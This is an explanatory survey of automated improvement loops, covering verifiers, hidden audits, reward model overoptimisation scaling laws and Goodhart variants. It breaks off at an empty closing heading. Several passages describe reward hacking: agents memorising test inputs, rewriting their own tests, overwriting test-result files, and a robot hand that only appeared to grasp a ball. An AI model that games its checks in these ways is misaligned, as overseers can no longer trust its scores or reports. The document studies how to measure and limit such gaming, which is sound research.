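# Verifier strictness, hidden audits and optimiser pressure in automated improvement loops

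## The loop, its verifier and its hidden audit

In an automated improvement loop, software proposes candidate solutions, scores them with an automatic check, keeps or reinforces the best, and repeats the process from there. Engineers use these loops to write programs, search for mathematical constructions and train language models. The automatic check, called the verifier, can be a test suite, a scoring function or a trained model. The loop selects candidates only by the verifier's score, so the score can rise while the quality of the work stays the same or falls. Finding out whether the work has improved requires a hidden audit, which is a separate check of quality whose items and results the loop cannot access.

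Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop inside AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. A language model takes some of the better-scoring programs in the current population and writes altered versions of them. Deterministic code, typically provided by the user, runs each new program and scores it, for example by the density of a packing that the program has found. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe a version in which a coding agent edits its own code, runs a test suite, keeps the version that passes more tests, and repeats. Other loops replace selection with training, which adjusts the weights of the model that makes the proposals.

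All of these loops have a proposer, a verifier and a selection or training step. The audit is optional. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifier is the loop's only measure of whether an attempt succeeded, so if the verifier has a flaw, the loop optimises for it.

### A coding agent with two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. In each task, an agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite. It writes code, runs the visible suite and revises, for a budget of N steps. The researchers use a second, hidden suite only for evaluation. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. If the task is to build a SQL database, for example, they test reading rows, joining tables and grouping results separately. The hidden tests combine features, for instance in a single query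 that joins two tables, groups the rows and then filters the groups. The hidden suite adds no requirement that the specification lacks, and each task comes with a reference program that passes both suites, so full marks on both are possible. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

Here the agent is the proposer, the visible suite is the verifier and the hidden suite is the audit. Write V(c) for the share of visible tests that a candidate program c passes, and H(c) for the share of hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

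Δ(c) = V(c) − H(c).

Measured progress over a run is the gain in V. True progress is the gain on the intended task, which the audit estimates by the gain in H. The gain in V minus the gain in H is the change in Δ. In an invented example, V rises from 10% to 95% while H rises from 10% to 55%. Measured progress is 85 points, estimated true progress is 45, and Δ has grown by 40. If further steps take V to 98% while H falls to 50%, measured progress over those steps is still positive, but estimated true progress is negative.

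Zhao and colleagues call any positive Δ reward hacking, the usual name for raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. That label is too strong, because Δ measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the cause. A program that memorises the test inputs in a lookup table has a positive Δ, but so does a genuine attempt with a bug in the way two features share data.

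Research on reward models uses different terms for the same two scores. Researchers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimise against such a model and call its score the proxy reward. The gold reward is the score they treat as the truth in the experiment. It comes from a larger reward model because human labels are expensive. Overoptimisation is the stage at which more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

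### Strictness

A strict verifier accepts only candidates that meet demanding requirements. Two error rates quantify strictness: the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. For example, a database test that requires the exact wording of an error message will reject correct programs that word it differently, while a test that checks only that some error occurred may accept a program that raises the wrong one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term "accepted error" for a candidate that passes the verifier but fails the intended task.

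Both faults occur in test suites that people have reviewed at length. Zhang and colleagues recount how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's makers drew a cleaned set of 500 from the tasks that passed the screening, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

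Some verifiers have an adjustable threshold that sets their strictness. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one component proposes possible errors in a written solution and another estimates the probability that each is substantial. The highest probability is the solution's rejection score, and the verifier rejects any solution whose score reaches a threshold t. Lowering t makes the verifier stricter. Varying t traces an ROC curve, which plots the share of correct work accepted against the share of wrong work accepted. A test suite offers coarser control. If a candidate must pass every test, adding a test can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse, so the false acceptance rate cannot rise and the false rejection rate cannot fall. Replacing a bad test with a good one can lower both rates, because it makes the verifier more accurate rather than just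 stricter.

The literature also uses "false-accept rate" for another quantity, and the two are easy to confuse. For *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), human reviewers judged 200 cases without knowing the intended labels, half of them built to be valid and half invalid. The verifier had wrongly accepted two, which gives a false acceptance rate of 2.0%, with the wrong cases as the denominator. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also gives a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but there it means that 2 of 101 accepted outputs were wrong. This share depends on how many candidates were correct to begin with. If p is the share of correct candidates, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

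share of accepted candidates that are wrong = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)].

With a and r both at 2%, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is 2% when half of all candidates are correct, but 50% when only 2% are correct. A verifier that looks excellent on a balanced sample can therefore accept as many errors as real solutions if the task is hard enough.

The error rates also change while the loop runs, because each is an average over a population of candidates that the loop is designed to change. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents, argues that a verifier's effective false acceptance rate tends to rise as generators find what it wrongly accepts, and so recommends estimating both rates instead of declaring them.

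### Audit strength

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a formal reason for bringing in evidence from outside the loop. They consider any gate that decides on an edit using only what the agent itself can observe. Let a be the probability that the gate accepts an edit that makes things worse, and r the probability that it rejects one that does not. Then

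a + r ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two situations assign to any one observable event. If good and bad edits leave nearly the same visible evidence, with TV at 0.1, say, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. Changing the strictness of the gate then only moves errors from one side to the other. The bound is conditional. Where visible evidence separates good edits from bad ones well, it has little force, and an outside audit helps only as far as it adds to that separation.

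How well an audit measures true quality depends on several properties, including its size, accuracy and coverage, and no accepted formula combines them into one number. If the 93 hidden tests were independent draws from the uses that matter, and a program could handle 60% of those uses, its measured pass rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many tests. Adding tests does not make the individual tests more accurate, and hidden tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Coverage is a separate property, since an audit made of combined queries gives no evidence on whether the database survives a crash.

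How secret an audit is depends on how much information about it reaches the optimiser. An agent may know nothing about the audit's items but still learn its score after every attempt. Each score can guide the next attempt, so past uses of the audit affect how secret it is. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) cautions that adaptive reuse of a held-out set can easily lead to overfitting to that set.

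### Optimiser pressure

Pressure is how hard the loop selects on the verifier's score. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the loop draws n candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. For the database task, the model would write n complete programs independently, and the loop would keep the one that passes the most visible tests. The number n measures the pressure, and the model itself does not change.

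In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The adjusted model generates the next batch, so selection accumulates over training steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is typically 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not.

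KL divergence gives both methods a common unit, though not, as it turns out, a fair comparison. It measures how far the optimised distribution of outputs, π, has moved from the starting distribution, π₀:

KL = average over outputs y drawn from π of log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimised system, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case, in which a loop keeps drawing until a sample lands in some accepted set, then keeps that sample. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. It is 0.69 nats if half of all draws land there and 2.30 nats if a tenth do.

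For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible output has a rank u, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Under the starting distribution u is uniform, and the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, and it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples adds about 4.5 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, which is one reason people who want more optimisation pressure use reinforcement learning.

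Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value many papers had assumed. It comes close when outputs have distinct scores and the same output rarely appears twice among the n. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula can also overstate the divergence when the verifier is pass/fail, even if the outputs are long and varied. Once nearly every batch contains a passing program, drawing more programs adds almost no selection, because the verifier cannot rank one pass above another.

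Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can move both rewards while adding little divergence. Within one method, KL divergence is a reasonable measure of the amount of optimisation.

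Researchers often cannot read the output probabilities of the models that coding agents run on. In those cases they usually measure optimiser pressure in search steps, but step counts also need interpreting. In SpecBench, an outer search program decides which version of the code the agent works on next. The Autoresearch strategy keeps the version with the best visible score so far, while the Linear strategy refines a single chain and returns the last version, whatever its score. Twenty steps of Autoresearch therefore involve more explicit selection on the visible test suite than twenty steps of Linear, although under both strategies the agent reads the test results and revises the code to suit them.

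### Report, gate or training label

An audit can serve as a report at the end, as a gate that candidates must pass, or as a source of training labels. SpecBench uses its hidden suite as a report. The researchers compute H after the run ends, and nothing returns to the agent. This arrangement keeps the audit most separate from the optimisation, but it is fragile, because a developer who reads the report, changes a setting and runs the loop again has begun to select on the audit by hand.

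Guo and colleagues build a gate. In the loops they study, the agent rewrites its own tests along with its own code, so a good score may reflect easy tests. Before an edit takes effect, their system runs the new version and the current one on hidden cases and accepts the edit if

new score ≥ current score − slack.

The slack, which allows for small losses, is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of the current score. In the database example, with a current hidden score of 60% and a slack of 3 points, an edit that scores 58% would be accepted and one that scores 55% would be rejected. The rule blocks clear regressions but does not require improvement. After a rejection, the system restores both the code and the tests to their earlier state. The agent learns only whether the edit was accepted. Guo and colleagues also keep a separate final evaluation that never affects acceptance,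 because a score used to select edits is no longer an independent measure of the result. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle when they improve a system that writes verifiers. They keep an edit only if it raises agreement with official verdicts on the validation tasks, and they hold back the test tasks.

A gate can also control changes to the verifier. Iacob and colleagues let the evaluator change during a run, but they promote a new one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, calls for testing any change to the evaluator on an independent suite to prevent score inflation.

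An audit is most deeply involved in the loop when its results are used as training labels. In Moya and colleagues' scheme, an audit reveals whether a response that the verifier accepted is correct. The training algorithm then uses these labels to make accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely.

Gates and labels both pass information from the audit back to the optimiser, but in different amounts. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so ten rounds of gating reveal at most ten bits. Returning the number of hidden tests passed, out of 93, could reveal up to 6.6 bits each time. A label reveals less than that per item, but it applies to a particular response, and the algorithm acts on it directly.

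To find how one of the three settings affects measured and true progress, the other two must stay fixed, which takes some care. Consider a loop that keeps the first program to pass every visible test. If a stricter suite cuts the chance of passing from one half to one tenth, the KL divergence of the kept program rises from 0.69 to 2.30 nats, so the stricter suite also raises the pressure. A gate adds selection too. The simplest experiments avoid both complications by holding the verifier fixed, keeping the gold score out of the loop and varying only the pressure.

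## What happened when models were optimised against a proxy reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment at OpenAI in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation, to find out how far a loop can optimise against a learned proxy before the true reward starts to fall. They replaced human judges with a large reward model throughout, because fitting a curve takes measurements at many levels of optimisation pressure and the differences between them are small.

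### Design of the experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A starting model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people, produced pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response that the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

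The model being optimised, called the policy, had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In both cases the gold model scored the results, but the optimiser never received those scores. The researchers rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one and shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero.

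One prompt in the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 draws, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. It was still the highest at 1,000 draws. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Gold scores on a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

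### The two fitted laws

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward first rose with optimisation and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with the variable d = √KL, because KL divergence grows roughly as the square of a small change and its square root therefore behaves like a distance. Writing R for the gold reward, they fitted

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

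The constants a and b are positive and depend on the proxy, and a value fitted for one law can't be used in the other. In both laws, a governs the early gain and b governs the loss that builds up as d grows. Gao and colleagues attribute that loss mainly to outputs moving away from the data the proxy was trained on.

The peak of each curve follows from setting its derivative to zero. For best-of-n,

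dR/dd = a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b).

The KL divergence at the peak is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward there is a²/(4b). The reward is back at its starting level when d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. (One of Gao and colleagues' plots labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score. Under their law it is the position of the maximum, and the height is a²/(4b).)

For reinforcement learning,

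dR/dd = a − b − b·log d = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1).

The gold reward at this peak is b·exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Relative to where it peaks, the reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly.

The exponential also makes the position of that peak very sensitive to the fit. Suppose a/b is 3, which puts the peak at 54.6 nats. If the true value of b is 10% smaller, the peak moves to about 106 nats. Reducing b by 10% in the best-of-n law raises the KL divergence at its peak by only 23%.

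The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but that version extrapolated much worse. A power law needed an extra parameter, and its best fits had small exponents, which made it closely resemble the logarithmic form.

### A worked best-of-n example

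With a = 1 and b = 0.2, values invented for illustration, the law becomes R = d(1 − 0.2d). The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives the value of d for each n.

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| about 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

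The first ten draws bring 72% of the largest possible gain. Going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 lowers the gold reward from 1.25 to about 1.16, slightly less than 100 draws would have given. The average proxy reward keeps rising over the whole range, because adding draws can never lower the best proxy score among them. A developer who watched only the proxy would therefore see steady progress while drawing 600 times as many samples as the 100-draw result needed.

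The curve is flat near its top. Rewriting the law as R = 1.25 − 0.2(d − 2.5)² shows that any n between about 430 and 5,200 comes within 1% of the peak, so an audit used to choose n would not have to find the peak exactly. The decline past the peak is also slow, and the gold reward would return to zero only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. With these coefficients, going past the peak at any practical n wastes effort and loses part of the gain, but does not leave the outputs worse than at the start. A proxy with a larger b would do more damage.

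### Testing the law in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment, because a curve with two free constants can fit a hump in existing data without predicting new data correctly.

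The corresponding test for reinforcement learning is weaker because the researchers chose the logarithmic form after seeing the full runs. They then fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest of the run.

The proxy reward was harder to fit than the true reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly, and for both methods the fitted curves underestimated it when extended to higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues left the problem open, so their laws predict the true reward but not the proxy reward, and there is no fitted law for the gap between the two.

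### Proxy size, preference data and policy size

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted proxies of every size, so only b varied. When a is fixed, a smaller b means that gold reward peaks later and higher. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict a proxy's best attainable gold reward from its size. They left out of the fits two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and did not follow the trend.

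More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. The researchers checked whether the small datasets had simply given the proxies too few training steps. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while random guessing gives log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as the four passes, brought the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold reward, so the proxies had lacked new comparisons rather than training steps. The threshold may be peculiar to this setup, because larger proxies did not cross it noticeably earlier, and Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

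The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the experiment produced no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss might be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how each had reached that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If this held, a developer could use validation loss to estimate, before optimising against a proxy, how much optimisation it would withstand.

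In the experiment, a policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

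### The KL penalty

Developers often try to restrain reinforcement learning by charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. In place of the proxy reward alone, the algorithm maximises

proxy reward − c·log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where c sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is c times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient c in one set of reinforcement learning runs and set it to zero in all the others. The penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early, at the same KL divergence.

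At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs but showed no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between measured and true progress. A developer comparing the two runs by proxy score would have preferred the penalised one for no good reason. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also has a built-in restraint that keeps each new policy close to a recent one, and they could not explain why this restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

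### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also far more before the gold reward began to fall. This difference does not show that reinforcement learning is the gentler method.

The difference comes from how quickly each method increases KL divergence. With best-of-n, KL divergence grows only about as fast as log n. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew approximately as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

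*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran PPO against small proxy reward models, and the first-round policies' gold scores fell below zero only beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the standard formula, best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to reach that divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets best-of-n select from about 60,000 draws, but may allow very little optimisation with PPO.

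Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, which both methods raise. However, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gain in gold reward, though it eventually reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n.

### Optimisation without a separate reward model

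Some training methods use preference data directly, without building a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses in which one is preferred and adjusts the policy to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the other, measuring both against the starting model. Because the optimiser has no separate proxy to query during training, one might hope that overoptimisation would not occur.

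Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it did not. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise wrongly ordered pairs differently, and tested each method at seven settings of the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

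For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with looser limits often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, so the decline does not require repeated training on the same examples. Such training is known to exploit the length of summaries, but correcting for length changed the curves without removing the decline. A smaller set of runs with a different model and dataset gave similar curves.

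Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning law to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Gao's best-of-n law, a quadratic in d (√KL), fitted about equally well. These results support √KL as the right horizontal axis, but don't show which of the two laws is better. They also only measure how well each curve matches the data used to fit it, which is a weaker test than Gao's best-of-n prediction. Neither law can hold for win rates at every distance, because both eventually go to minus infinity and a win rate cannot fall below zero.

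Model size mattered more here than policy size did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion model was less prone to it and showed little or none under IPO. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the trained policy is also an implicit reward model. It scores each response by the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies were more robust in Gao's experiment.

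The results do clash on whether a proxy's score on preference data predicts how it will behave under optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward ordered pairs of responses had no visible relation to the win rate. That counts against using the score as a predictor, at least for these methods.

### Retraining the proxy during optimisation

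So far the proxy has stayed fixed. In practice, developers who train on human feedback often stop, collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues did not run this procedure but worked out what their law implies for it. Divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. If the coefficients are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

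R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining k times thus adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. Each extra round adds less than the one before, because log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four.

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round the gold model labelled new pairs for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, with most of the improvement in the first three, but a small amount remained at the end. The best results came from training each proxy on all the preferences collected so far and restarting the policy from its original state.

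The diminishing returns resemble Gao's log k, but the experiment does not confirm the formula, because a policy that restarts each round does not accumulate distance and the coefficients should change as the proxy learns from a growing dataset. The variant closest to Gao's assumptions, in which each round continues from the last policy, did badly. Once such a policy had overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with a retrained proxy. Too much optimiser pressure early in a loop may therefore cause damage that retraining the proxy does not repair.

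### What a gold model leaves untested

A gold reward model measures how far a proxy departs from another model, not from what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48, though most people would call the sponge the right answer. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human labels can also depart from human intentions, and their experiment does not capture that error. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

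The gold and proxy models also had the same GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If a proxy and its gold model share a weakness, such as giving too much credit to confident wording, outputs that exploit it will score well on both, and the experiment will understate the harm. The policies could not deliberately manipulate a proxy, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for systems that can.

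The rise and fall also appears with human judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, trained summarising models with PPO under stronger and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with reference ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The researchers also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference text, and human preference peaked sooner and much lower than it did with the learned reward models. There are too few human measurements to test the exact form of a law, but they show that overoptimisation is not an artefact of the gold model.

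It is less certain how soon the peak comes with human labels, because people, unlike Gao's gold model, do not always label the same pair the same way. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a simulator for research on human feedback, compared human preferences with two kinds of simulated ones. Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation increased, both with human preferences and with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose answers the researchers flipped 25% of the time. Win rates did not decline in the range tested when the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt. Those labels agreed with the human majority slightly more often than the pool's did, but varied much less.

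Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation without any noise in the labels, so noise isn't necessary for it. But the AlpacaFarm researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make overoptimisation stronger by producing a worse reward model. If they are right, experiments that use a noiseless gold model will tend to overstate how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy trained on human labels before its true performance starts to fall.

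## What limits the optimisation a proxy can bear

The laws that Gao and colleagues fitted describe how gold reward rises and falls, but do not explain the pattern. Selection is part of the reason. Every proxy score contains some error, so the candidate with the highest score is likely to have an error in its favour. This explains why measured progress exceeds true progress, but not why true performance declines.

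### Selection on truth plus noise

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a model in which the proxy equals the true goal plus normally distributed noise. Write V for a candidate's true quality, X for the error and U = V + X for the proxy score. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, and that both average zero. Among candidates with a proxy score of u,

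average V = u · Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so the expected true gain is 2 when the proxy gain is 4. Symmetry gives the same answer, because when V and X have the same distribution and add up to 4, each averages 2.

The overstatement grows with optimiser pressure. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 draws has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000 draws, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29, so the overstatement and the true gain both roughly double.

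In this model, more selection never lowers average true quality. The slope of average true quality against the proxy score is the variance of V among candidates with that score, divided by Var(X), which cannot be negative. This holds for any distribution of V, as long as the noise is normal and independent of V. The fall in true quality in Gao and colleagues' experiment must therefore come from something this model leaves out.

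Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat because the developer can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a score. The discount corrects the forecast, but it changes which candidate wins only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, with Var(V) = 1, a score of 3 with a noise variance of one third predicts a true quality of 2.25, while a score of 4 with a noise variance of 1 predicts only 2.

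### Other ways for the proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three more ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its goal.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

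*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without adding any learning. Similarly, a coding agent that overwrites the file of test results raises its verifier's score without improving the code.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

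Only extremal Goodhart fits the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw under best-of-n. Best-of-n selects from the outputs of an unchanged model, and the proxy scores only the text, so there is no causal intervention and no opponent. This does not explain what kind of error makes high proxy scores a bad sign.

### Heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how much optimisation a proxy can bear depends partly on how common its extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

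Suppose the proxy's error exceeds a large value t with probability of about 1/t³. A policy could give its usual answers 99% of the time and produce outputs with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least about 10, while its KL divergence from the original policy would be about 0.15 nats. If instead one in 100,000 answers had an error above 1,000,000, the proxy reward would rise at least as much, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

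Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, the gain in true quality approaches zero as the KL divergence does. The result does not require error and quality to be independent, and it covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

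A KL penalty therefore does not help. Whatever the penalty coefficient, a policy of this kind can raise the reward and lower the penalty at the same time. A cap on KL divergence fails too, since these policies stay under any cap.

Heavy tails also undermine plain selection. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the kept candidates returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because nearly all of them pass through extreme error. If quality and error instead had the same heavy-tailed distribution, true quality would still account for half of any score on average, by the symmetry argument.

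In these results, true quality ends at its starting level rather than below it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which law applies.

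The theorem about KL penalties proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which could still bring real gains. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with a verifier that returns only 0 or 1. But a bound can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of an extreme loss.

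### Errors that depend on quality

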